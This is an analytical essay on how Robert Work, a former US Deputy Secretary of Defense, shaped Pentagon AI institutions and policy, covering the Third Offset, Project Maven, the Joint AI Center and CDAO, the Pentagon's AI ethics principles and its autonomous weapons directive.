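# Robert Work's influence on Pentagon AI institutions and defense AI policy

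## Who Robert Work is and what he set out to change

Robert O. Work is a retired US Marine Corps colonel who served as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-ranking post in the Pentagon, from May 2014 to July 2017. As deputy, he led the Third Offset, an effort to counter Chinese and Russian military advances with artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous systems, and new ways of organizing and fighting. Shortly before leaving, he signed the memo that created Project Maven, a team whose first job was to apply machine learning to drone video. The Defense Department has since built a central AI office, adopted ethical principles for AI, and reissued its policy on autonomous weapons. It is hard to say how much of this resulted from Work's influence, because he held real power for three years, advised from outside for several more, and had many ideas that other people also held.

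Work joined the Marines as an artillery officer and retired in 2001 after 27 years. He then joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. The center had earlier helped the Pentagon develop wargames against an imaginary opponent resembling a rising China, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's joint history office. Those games already featured uncrewed vehicles with some autonomy. Work was Under Secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013 and then, for a year, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank. There he and Shawn Brimley, the director of studies, published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* in January 2014. It urged the armed forces to prepare for a future of uncrewed and autonomous systems.

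Work served as deputy secretary of defense under Chuck Hagel, Ashton Carter and James Mattis, during the Obama and Trump administrations. He was later vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), according to *Robert Work*, a profile from the industry association NDIA. SCSP's *Who We Are* lists him as an adviser to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group. An undated CNAS biography, *Robert O. Work*, also lists him as a board member of the weapons maker Raytheon and an adviser to Govini, a data analytics firm. Some of his later advice therefore concerned markets in which he had an interest.

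### What a deputy secretary can do

The U.S. Code's *10 U.S.C. · Chapter 4* lets the Secretary of Defense decide what powers the deputy has. On 18 February 2015, the day after taking office, Carter signed the Department of Defense directive *Deputy Secretary of Defense* (2015), which gave Work by name "full power and authority to act for the Secretary of Defense" except where the law forbids it. It also made him the department's chief operating officer. Work could therefore use a memo to create a team, assign it a task and tell the armed services to cooperate. But a memo binds only the Defense Department, and a later secretary or deputy can cancel it.

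The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the deputy manages the annual process in which the services and agencies turn strategy into a five-year funding plan. According to the Department of Defense's *Deputy's Management Action Group (DMAG)*, the deputy also co-chairs the main forum where civilian and military leaders argue over resources. Gentile and colleagues report a small example of how Work used this position. When the Pentagon's cost and program analysts wanted to commission a study of suicide among service members, Work refused because he wanted the office to concentrate on new military capabilities. Its analysts went on to review ways of countering Chinese and Russian defenses.

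These plans needed funding from Congress, and Work did not expect a large sum at first. In late 2015 he told an audience to expect $12 billion to $15 billion, not $30 billion, in the 2017 budget for wargames, experiments and demonstrations.

### Two earlier offsets and the problem of parity

An offset strategy is a plan to cancel an opponent's military advantage with a different, usually technological, advantage. Work (2015) said in a speech at CNAS, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, that the United States had done this twice. In the 1950s it could not match the size of the Soviet army in Europe, so it deployed battlefield nuclear weapons, some small enough for a battalion to fire. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range nuclear arms. Answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons now risked a general nuclear war, and American leaders no longer thought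 the threat to do so was believable.

In 1973 the Pentagon therefore started a research planning program to look for alternatives. The planners proposed conventional weapons accurate enough to do much of what small nuclear weapons could. The United States combined these guided munitions with new sensors and stealth aircraft, intending to destroy successive waves of a Soviet attack before they reached the front. According to Work, the head of the Soviet General Staff concluded that such weapons would stop his forces as effectively as tactical nuclear arms.

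Work borrowed the word "offset" from Paul Kaminski, who had a leading role in developing stealth technology. Kaminski used "offset strategy" for both episodes in a talk that appeared on YouTube in January 2014. Work watched it, spoke to Kaminski, and took from him what he called the narrative "hook" for his own plans. Gentile and colleagues caution that the labels "First Offset" and "Second Offset" came after the events, and that the Third Offset's advocates did most to spread them. They also point out that the Warsaw Pact never invaded, so nobody can show that either offset would have worked in battle. The history was useful for persuading the Pentagon, but it is weak evidence that a third offset would succeed.

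Work based his case for acting more on what he saw in China and Russia. For about 25 years, the United States had been nearly the only country able to find distant targets and strike them with large numbers of guided weapons. He argued that both rivals were now close to firing salvos as dense, accurate and long-range as American ones. They had also spent heavily on cyber, electronic and anti-satellite weapons to disrupt the networks that American forces depend on.

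In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025), Grant, an aide to Work at the time, explained why mere equality in weapons was alarming. In a war over Taiwan, China could use all its forces close to home, while the United States would have to cross the Pacific and operate from a few ports and airfields, so its forces would be outnumbered. Grant's argument depends on how nearly equal the weapons were, which Gentile and colleagues do not settle. They report that defense planners perceived a loss of the American edge, but they do not test that perception against intelligence assessments. The White House resisted language that treated China as a potential adversary until the end of the Obama administration.

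Work also expected the third offset to differ from the earlier two, and he did not promise that it would bring a 40-year lead. In a January 2015 speech, summarized in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Different This Time*, he said that the United States faced more than one opponent, that these opponents were matching American advances much faster, and that commercial companies now led in many of the relevant technologies.

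### The battle network hypothesis

Work's proposed remedy was to put AI and autonomy into every part of what he called the battle network. The network has four parts, which he described as grids: sensors that find targets, a command system that passes information and orders, weapons and other means of producing effects, and the logistics that sustain them. If two sides have similar missiles, the one whose network sees and acts first has the advantage. Work thought adding AI and autonomy would make American forces sharply more effective than an opponent with comparable weapons, but he was fairly open that this was a hypothesis. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he said the Third Offset "basically hypothesizes" a new era of people and machines working together.

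His best illustration was a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of warships. One flies high and monitors how the ships defend themselves. If it detects a tactic that is not in its library, it reports back, a learning machine generates a response, and a human commander approves a software change for the next seven missiles. Work admitted that many people in the Defense Department doubted whether anyone could perfect such a network or protect it from attack.

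Work credited much of the hypothesis to the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon. He told Eliason (2017), in *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, that the board had recommended injecting AI and autonomous systems into the battle network. David, Nielsen and Llorens write in *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy* that the under secretary for acquisition requested the study behind this advice, and that it found both substantial benefits and potential perils. The study's members believed that AI and autonomy had reached an inflection point, although Work acknowledged that they could not prove it. They recommended pilot projects to demonstrate the benefits to troops. The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* pointed out that they did not look at catastrophic failures in any depth.

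The Defense Science Board (2016) probably gave a precise form, and some scientific authority, to a view that Work already held. Gentile and colleagues include the board's study in their account of his thinking between June and November 2014, which looks too early. The board finished gathering information in August 2015 and released its report the following June. Work had published his own report on robotic warfare and launched the Third Offset before the board finished gathering information.

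### Five building blocks and the decision to kill

In speeches in November and December 2015 Work divided the technology into five building blocks. The examples below come from the December speech.

| Building block | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous deep learning systems | Machines that learn from data and respond faster than people can | Israel's Iron Dome air defense, which holds fire when a rocket is heading for empty ground |
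| Human-machine collaboration | Machines helping people to understand a situation and decide | The F-35 pilot's helmet, which displays processed information from all around the aircraft |
| Assisted human operations | Equipment that helps a person perform a task | Wearable electronics with combat apps for infantry |
| Human-machine combat teaming | People and uncrewed systems operating together | The Army's Apache helicopter with the Gray Eagle drone |
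| Network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons | Weapons that keep working under jamming and cyberattack | The Small Diameter Bomb, with changes that let it operate without GPS |

The categories were loose. Iron Dome is a better example of a machine deciding quickly than of a machine learning. Work also changed the name of the last block during the December speech, from "semi-autonomous weapons" in the body to "autonomous weapons" in his summary a few minutes later. That is a large difference in a debate about who controls lethal force, and it would be unwise to treat either phrase as settled weapons policy.

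Work was more definite about lethal force, saying that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use" it. He accepted that machines could act on their own to defend against incoming missiles or cyberattacks too fast for a human operator. His argument was partly about political systems. Russia's chief of general staff had predicted fully robotic military units, and Work supposed that authoritarian governments would prefer total automation because they distrust their own people. He saw America's strength in skilled people with machines to help them.

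Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he repeated the point in 2016, assuring an Air Force audience that nobody was trying to build "Skynet", the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films. But a few months later he told Eliason that keeping humans in the decision cycle of robotic systems was still "a debate we have to have." As deputy, he had a firm conviction and an exception for defense, but had not worked out how to apply them to more autonomous weapons. He did not offer fuller principles until 2021.

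### The panel and the Breakfast Club

To move these ideas through the Pentagon, Work created the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel (ACDP) in the fall of 2014. Hagel announced it on 15 November, together with a wider innovation initiative. Work co-chaired the panel with the second-ranking official in national intelligence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its quarterly meetings usually had 15 to 20 attendees, including representatives of the four armed services and the regional commands. The chairs reviewed wargame results and approved grants for services that wanted to test new ways of fighting. The panel also supervised three "pathfinder" projects: an AI effort to help analysts use satellite imagery against the North Korean missile threat, a space operations center shared by the military and the intelligence agencies, and Project Maven.

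The Breakfast Club, a group of mainly colonels, lieutenant colonels and civilians of similar rank, did the panel's detailed work. It met every other Wednesday morning in Work's conference room. Members drafted papers, set the panel's agenda, vetted some of Work's speeches and searched the Pentagon for promising ideas. Grant, who directed the ACDP, told Manea that a good idea makes no progress in the Pentagon until a senior leader adopts it, and that the panel's job was to find such ideas and bring them to Work.

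Many participants were unconvinced at first. Ylli Bajraktari, another of Work's aides, estimated that a third of the Breakfast Club believed in the Third Offset, a third came because they were ordered to, and a third were curious skeptics. The services worried that spending on new technology would cost them ships, squadrons and brigades. Attitudes softened over time, according to the people Gentile and colleagues interviewed. Several had served under Work or alongside him, so their judgment that the effort succeeded should be treated with some caution, though they were frank about the resistance. The panel and the club both wound down in 2017. After that, any lasting effect had to come through the projects they had started, the people who had taken part, and the arguments Work's successors kept.

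### Separating influence from resemblance

Work objected to sole credit. In a November 2015 conversation recorded in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, he traced Third Offset thinking back to the Strategic Capabilities Office, which Carter had set up in 2012 to find new uses for existing weapons. He joked that the effort would be a failure if people remembered it as "Bob Work's Third Offset Strategy."

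Because so many people were involved, claims about Work's influence need to be sorted by the strength of their evidence. The strongest evidence is an order that Work signed. It has a date, a text and an addressee, and it establishes who started an organization, even if others later shaped it.

Work's influence is harder to judge when officials adopted a step after he recommended it. The sequence can be checked, and close agreement in wording or an acknowledgment from the officials strengthens the case that he influenced them, but they may have been planning the same step anyway. Work also made some of his recommendations as a member of a commission, so those can't be credited to him alone.

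The weakest evidence of Work's influence is an idea or phrase of his that appears in someone else's policy, because two people can reach the same idea separately or take it from the same source. For example, Work held that machines should support people, but two years before he became deputy, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012) had already described the value of uncrewed systems as extending human capability rather than directly replacing people. A later Pentagon document with the same principle might owe it to Work, to the board or to neither, and only a record of how its drafters arrived at the idea could show which.

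## Orders, laws and testimony: from Project Maven to the Chief Digital and AI Office

Work's clearest mark on the Pentagon's AI institutions is a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He signed it on 26 April 2017, less than three months before he left office. He wrote that "numerous studies" had made the case for using AI across military operations, but that the department had so far taken only "tentative steps".

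The team's first task was narrow. Drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to help review it in the campaign against Islamic State. The software would detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst. The team had to organize the labeling of training data, find enough computing power, and fit the algorithms into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. If the sprints succeeded, it would move on to other areas of defense intelligence. Work also told the team to consolidate existing AI projects in defense intelligence, which gave a small, new group a claim on programs that others ran.

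Work put the under secretary of defense for intelligence in charge of oversight and made that official's director for warfighter support, Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, head of the team. Senior officials from the services, the Joint Staff and the general counsel's office sat on a steering group, but the team reported directly to Work every month, and he wanted the first update within five days. The memo included no budget. Work set a three-month deadline for turning the memo into a more formal directive, and that deadline fell in the month he left.

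Marine Col. Drew Cukor ran the team day to day. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he said that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object that mattered in the fight against Islamic State. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He did not think the Pentagon could buy a finished product, because the data had to be cleaned and labeled first and the algorithms improved continually afterward. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

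The memo shows that Work founded Maven, but not whose idea it was. Grant, who had directed Work's panel, the ACDP, told Manea that most of the Pentagon's AI work at the time consisted of "hobby projects". Work wanted something that troops could see and use, and then "along came Project Maven". Grant called it "probably the best example" of how the panel brought good ideas to Work for his backing. He was describing his own panel's success eight years later, so he was probably somewhat generous. On his account, Work was Maven's sponsor more than its inventor. That fits the memo, in which Work relied on other people's studies and provided the authority to act on them.

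### The founding of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive not related to Jack Shanahan, succeeded Work as deputy secretary. On 27 June 2018 he signed the memo that created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and told the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to set it up. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described the center's job as providing common standards, tools, data and expertise for the whole department. The armed services had to coordinate with Deasy on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year but kept authority over smaller ones. Deasy had 30 days to propose the center's first large projects. Patrick Shanahan had already chosen Maven as one of them.

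The JAIC also took people from Maven. Jack Shanahan became its director, according to Defense One's *Project Maven Overseer Will Lead Pentagon’s New AI Center*, and Brendan McCord, who had joined Maven that June, was its chief architect. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, told the outlet that the JAIC was "in many ways, an expansion of what Maven started".

In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019), Jack Shanahan said that Maven had "directly informed" the center's approach. Maven had provided data, tools, and templates for contracting, testing and assessing AI in operations. The JAIC was already reusing some of these in responding to wildfires and hurricanes. Shanahan also named other models for the center, including the Pentagon's organization for defeating roadside bombs. Still, testimony from the officer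 who ran both bodies is good evidence that the JAIC benefited in practice from a team Work had founded.

In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended creating "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied research in AI and machine learning, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Carter accepted the recommendation that month. Work remained deputy secretary for about nine more months and created Maven in that time, but he did not create a center. Schmidt kept pressing for one, and in April 2018 he told the House Armed Services Committee that, of all the board's recommendations, the AI center seemed to have "the greatest traction" (*Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation*, 2019).

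When the JAIC opened, Work told Breaking Defense that the board had recommended such a center nearly a year and a half earlier, and that he wished it had not taken so long. Some of the delay had occurred while he was in office. Defense One acknowledged the board's recommendation but called Work the center's "real originator", without explaining why. Work's statement deserves more weight, because he credited the board when he could easily have claimed the credit himself.

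Mattis and his research chief, Michael Griffin, planned the center in the spring of 2018. Mattis told Congress on 12 April that he was considering a joint office to pull together the department's AI efforts. The next day, according to Doubleday's *Pentagon to establish Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018), Griffin said the center would include parts of the intelligence community. Military Times' *Pentagon developing artificial intelligence center* (2018) reported that Griffin had counted 592 projects with some AI in them and did not want to put them all under the center. He was still asking who should lead it and where to place it. Ten weeks later, Patrick Shanahan assigned the center to Deasy and left Griffin with no clear role in it.

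Congress provided a legal framework in section 238 of the defense authorization act for 2019. The section required the secretary of defense to appoint a senior official to coordinate work on AI and machine learning, and made that official responsible for a strategic plan, as Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018) explains. The act became law in August 2018, after Patrick Shanahan's memo, so it could not have ordered the JAIC's creation. But members had been pressing the Pentagon while the bill was moving through Congress. At the House Armed Services Committee's December 2018 hearing, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), Representative Jim Langevin recalled complaining in June about the department's "disjointed, ad hoc approach". Jack Shanahan later testified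 that his staff had used language from section 238 to define the JAIC's roles and missions.

### "A direct line" from Work's panel

The strongest claim for Work's part in the JAIC comes from Kathryn Harris, who had been Hagel's special assistant and took part in the Third Offset. She told Gentile and colleagues that Patrick Shanahan chaired the ACDP only once, and that at that meeting the members briefed him on Maven and on why they thought AI should be a priority. Harris believes the conversations that followed led to the JAIC, and she sees "a direct line" between the panel and the center.

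Harris's explanation is plausible. Patrick Shanahan made Maven the center's first project, and Grant recalled that the panel last met in June or July 2018, around the time of the JAIC memo. But Harris was inferring another person's motives, and Gentile and colleagues cite only her interview as support.

The history acknowledges this kind of problem. Most of the primary documents survive on hard drives and servers that were difficult to reach, so it relies heavily on interviews with participants. The documents obtained came mainly from a few people in the secretary's office or from participants' private files. The history presents recollections as people's views and states that it is not an audit. An account built this way is good at recovering what panel members thought they were doing, but weaker on what would have happened without them, because the people best placed to answer had worked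 on the effort.

The dates also limit Harris's claim. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed an AI center, and Carter had accepted the proposal, months before Patrick Shanahan arrived at the Pentagon. The briefing could explain why Shanahan acted on the idea, but it can't have been the source of the idea.

### Advice from outside the Pentagon

After July 2017, Work could only make recommendations. His best platform for them was the NSCAI, the AI commission that Congress created in the same 2019 act, with Schmidt as chair and Work as vice chair. One of the commission's early concerns was that the JAIC ranked too low in the hierarchy, because its director answered to the chief information officer, who had many other responsibilities and limited power over the armed services.

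In April 2021 Work said that if the Pentagon wanted AI to be its central technological effort, it had to elevate the JAIC, so the commission had recommended that the center report to the secretary or the deputy secretary (transcribed by Rev, 2021). Congress did this in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which moved the director's reporting line from the chief information officer to the deputy secretary, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. Congress' *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* requires the director to report to the deputy "without intervening authority" for two years, after which the deputy could extend the arrangement by notifying Congress.

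This is probably the best-documented case of Work's influence after he left office. The law followed the recommendation and closely matched it, and while the bill was pending, the NSCAI told a congressional committee that the bill contained some of the commission's proposals. But Work's individual contribution is impossible to measure, because the commission had 15 members and Schmidt had been campaigning for a strong AI center since 2016.

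Work's influence is easier to see in another of the commission's proposals. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* lists a steering committee on emerging technology chaired by the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a senior intelligence official. The ACDP's chairs held the same three posts, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, since Work had created that panel and was the commission's vice chair. In his April 2021 remarks, he presented the committee as the next step after the JAIC's promotion and argued that change on this scale needed leadership from the top.

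Work went further in September 2020, when he proposed that the JAIC do for AI what Admiral Hyman Rickover's office had done for nuclear propulsion. Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor program for more than three decades. His office controlled reactor design, set operating standards, and had a decisive say in who served on nuclear submarines. An AI center with comparable power could have told the armed services how to build and use AI. The JAIC had nothing close to that power, and Jack Shanahan had told the Senate in 2019 that coordinating the larger projects would not give the center control over how the services carried them out or paid for them.

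Jack Shanahan, who had retired by then, replied that Rickover had a single focus, which is a serious objection. A central office can master naval reactors because they are one kind of machine with one main purpose. The JAIC's first projects included drone imagery, helicopter maintenance, disaster relief and the detection of hackers, which differ in their data, users and consequences of failure. Rickover's example is more useful for a narrower job, such as setting common rules for testing, where one office could develop expertise without running every project.

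### How the CDAO compares with what Work and the NSCAI wanted

On 8 December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the Pentagon to create the post of chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. The new office (the CDAO) began work in February 2022 and reached full operation that June. It absorbed the JAIC, the office of the department's chief data officer, and Advana, a platform for analyzing data from across the Pentagon. It also absorbed the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists who typically left private jobs for a year or two to fix military software. Hicks wanted one senior official to be responsible for data, software and AI because poor data kept causing problems for AI projects.

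The table compares the new office with what Work and the commission had asked for.

| Request | Who made it | Did the CDAO satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the AI office reports to the secretary or deputy | NSCAI | Yes, until August 2025 |
| Three senior officials chair a committee on emerging technology | NSCAI | No; the CDAO is an office under one chief |
| The JAIC acts as the department's "AI accelerator", with better shared data | NSCAI | Mostly; the merger put AI and data under one official |
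| Every combatant command has an AI delivery team | NSCAI | Mostly; Hicks began sending data and AI teams to the commands in June 2021, before the CDAO existed |
| The AI office has authority like Rickover's | Work | No; the armed services kept their own AI programs and budgets |

The agreement is substantial, but it is weaker evidence than the 2021 act. Congress had already set the reporting line, and the law would have required Hicks to keep it until January 2023 whatever she thought of the commission. The teams for the combatant commands came only three months after the NSCAI's final report, which suggests influence, though the Pentagon may already have been planning them. The merger, the CDAO's most distinctive feature, was Hicks's decision. Work's more personal ideas had less effect. The CDAO did not reproduce his three-chair panel or receive the powers Rickover had.

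The CDAO later lost the direct line to the deputy secretary that the NSCAI had won for the JAIC. In August 2025, after a little over four and a half years of direct access, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Griffin had held when he was planning an AI center in 2018. The office kept its name and much of its work. There is a reasonable case for the change, since it put AI research and its military use under one official, but it was close to the opposite of what the commission had recommended.

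### What became of Maven

Maven outlasted the JAIC. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over most of it in 2023. By then "Maven" increasingly meant the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines information from many sensors on one screen and helps staff find and prioritize targets. In February 2024 American forces used Maven's algorithms to help identify targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria, and people checked the algorithms' suggestions.

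In March 2026 Feinberg directed that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. He also moved responsibility for it from the geospatial agency to the CDAO. American forces were using the system in their air campaign against Iran at the time.

Work can fairly claim to have started Project Maven, but his 2017 memo covered video analysis and other intelligence tasks, and Cukor had expected AI to be kept well away from choosing targets. Later officials, commanders and contractors turned Maven into a system for planning strikes, mostly after Work had lost the authority to give orders.

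## Comparing texts: the AI ethics principles and the autonomous weapons directive

Work had left the Pentagon before it adopted its AI ethics principles in February 2020 and the current version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The original directive dates from November 2012, when he was under secretary of the Navy, 18 months before he became deputy secretary. Any influence he had on these policies was therefore indirect, and most of the evidence for it is that his writing resembles the official texts.

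Work had one chance to change the weapons policy himself, when the Pentagon reissued the directive on 8 May 2017, less than two weeks after he signed the Maven memo. According to Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, the reissued version made no substantive change.

### The ethics principles and the Google protest

The five principles apply to all of the department's AI, including AI in weapons:

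- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and how it works, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
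- **Governable:** the department designs AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and keeps the ability to shut off a system that misbehaves.

The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group that had also proposed a central AI office, drafted the principles. It recommended them in October 2019 after about 15 months of consultation, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them the following February. The phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" closely resembles the 2012 directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the drafters had a Pentagon model for this wording that predated Work's time as deputy.

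If Work influenced the principles, he most likely did so through Project Maven. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo reported that Google was helping to build Maven's AI. Thousands of Google employees signed an internal petition against the contract, and nearly a dozen had resigned by May, according to C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative*. Google then announced it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published its own AI principles, which ruled out building weapons and included commitments on bias, safety and accountability.

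Work responded to the protesters during a panel at a Defense One event. Navy Capt. Sean Heritage, who worked at the Pentagon's office for dealing with technology companies, recalled him arguing that the protesters seemed to have less difficulty contributing to AI development in China. On this account, Work was accusing them of inconsistency, not proposing ethical rules for the Pentagon.

The timing suggests a connection between the protest and the principles. The board started work in the summer of 2018, just after Google's announcement, when the Pentagon needed commercial engineers. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, the department's 2022 plan for putting the principles into practice presented "responsible AI" as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption. But a purpose that officials described in 2022 is weak evidence of why the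 board started work in 2018. Establishing that the protest prompted the drafting would require the original request to the board or testimony from its members. Even then, Work's contribution would have been largely accidental, since he had started the project that people protested against.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a ship that an operator has chosen is semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches an area for any ship of a certain type is autonomous.

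Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean a person has to approve every shot. For most autonomous weapons, the main safeguard is a review by senior officials, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text, assigns both reviews to the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check the weapon's design, testing, legality and safeguards against failure.

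The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, along with some defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles or other equipment under an operator's supervision, and nonlethal systems, such as jammers, that act only against equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

The deputy's waiver was already in the 2012 text, so Work had that power for three years. He may never have had reason to use it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*.

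### What changed in 2023

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the revision line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The revision kept the standard of human judgment and the core definition of an autonomous weapon. Its most visible additions were the five ethics principles, a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review, and a working group to advise program managers and support the reviewers. The old directive had not made clear whom a program manager should approach to start a review.

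Some of the less visible changes tightened the policy. The 2012 text required weapons to complete an engagement within a time consistent with the commander's intentions, and the new one added a geographic limit. Officials must now review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially. The revision also defined a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a general type of tank. Scharre considered this the most significant clarification because it affects which weapons count as autonomous.

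Other changes loosened the directive. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons would work as intended, but now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. A supervised defensive weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it protects, and a new exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depended heavily on the word "defending". He said a robot carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and could use it if the robot wandered near enemy tanks.

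### Work's seven principles beside the directive

Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, published by CNAS in April 2021, proposed seven principles for using such weapons in combat. Work thought the directive's process for developing and approving weapons was still useful, but that existing policies were "not specific enough" about the link between a commander's decision to use a weapon and what the weapon then does. He also found the ethics principles too general for this purpose.

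The table compares Work's principles with both versions of the directive. Only ideas in the "new in 2023" column could have entered the directive because of his paper.

| Work's principle | Already in 2012 | New in 2023 | In Work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A responsible human chain of command directs every use | Commanders exercise judgment and follow the law and rules of engagement | – | The chain must set out objectives, methods and limits |
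| Only humans decide to start a sequence that may kill | A general requirement for human judgment | – | The explicit rule |
| Humans cannot transfer responsibility for using force to machines | – | Personnel remain responsible for using AI | The explicit ban on transfer |
| Anyone authorizing an attack knows enough about the weapon, target and surroundings | Training in the weapon's abilities and limits | – | Sufficient knowledge of the particular target and setting |
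| After a human starts the sequence, the weapon may finish it alone within set bounds | Finishing alone; time limits | Geographic limits | – |
| A deliberate human decision to make a lawful attack meets the standard of appropriate judgment | Continuous supervision is optional | – | The definition of what meets the standard |
| Commanders respond to signs of malfunction and investigate unintended attacks on noncombatants | A general aim of minimizing unintended attacks | Monitoring of weapons in service | The duty to investigate |

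The geographic limit is the provision most likely to reflect Work's influence. He wrote of "spatial, and temporal bounds" less than two years before the Pentagon added geography to its existing time limit. But the idea was familiar in the government before he published. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) recounts that in 2018 the American delegation to United Nations talks described programming an autonomous weapon to operate only within certain boundaries. Work's own paper describes an older example, a small loitering weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt missile launchers. The Pentagon tested it successfully but never fielded it, partly because leaders worried that the risk of hitting the wrong target would grow with the search area.

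The other two matches are weaker. The 2023 language on responsibility came from the ethics principles, which Esper had adopted 14 months before Work's paper appeared. The new monitoring rules mainly concern testing officials, who must watch for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for further tests. Work's principle concerned what commanders should do once they have evidence that something is wrong.

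In places, Work clearly borrowed from the directive. He wanted commanders to understand the "capabilities, and limitations of a weapon system's autonomy in realistic operational conditions", which is almost identical to a passage in the directive that Scharre does not mark as new. Work presented his principles as building on the directive, so some borrowing is to be expected.

His most original proposal was a definition of "appropriate" human judgment. In his view, a person who deliberately decides to carry out a lawful attack has met the standard, even if the weapon completes the remaining steps alone. He gave the example of an air-dropped munition that releases 40 small warheads, each finding its own armored vehicle within seconds. Requiring a person to approve each strike would take 40 operators. He also argued that requiring supervision in every case could push commanders toward unguided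 weapons, which might harm more civilians. The 2023 directive left "appropriate" undefined.

Work thanked Scharre and Michael Horowitz, among others, for comments on a draft of his paper. By January 2023 Horowitz directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, which receives requests for senior review, so at least one official close to the policy knew Work's proposals well. But Scharre had led the drafting of the original directive, and the Pentagon's ideas could just as easily have reached Work through him.

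### The commission's chapter on autonomous weapons

The NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021 with Work as vice chair, included a chapter called *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. Parts of the chapter are so close to Work's paper, published the following month, that the two texts almost certainly draw on the same draft. Both argue that humans can remain accountable without overseeing every step of an attack. Both call a blanket requirement for human control at every step "neither realistic nor desirable", and follow this with the same warning about unguided weapons.

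The commission was more satisfied with existing policy than Work was in his own paper. It judged that the Pentagon, under its existing procedures, could produce safe and reliable autonomous weapons and use them lawfully, and it endorsed the department's standard of human judgment. The two positions are compatible if the procedures for approving weapons were sound but the guidance for using them was limited. Still, the commission's chapter gave the Pentagon more reason to keep the directive than to rewrite it.

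The commissioners were somewhat more specific than Work about when people should step in. They wrote that a weapon operating for a long time in a city might need more frequent human authorization than one under water or in space, where conditions are more predictable and people are fewer. The 2023 directive does not vary authorization by environment in this way. It requires a weapon to stop or seek further input from its operator if it cannot complete an engagement within its limits, as the 2012 version already did for the time limit.

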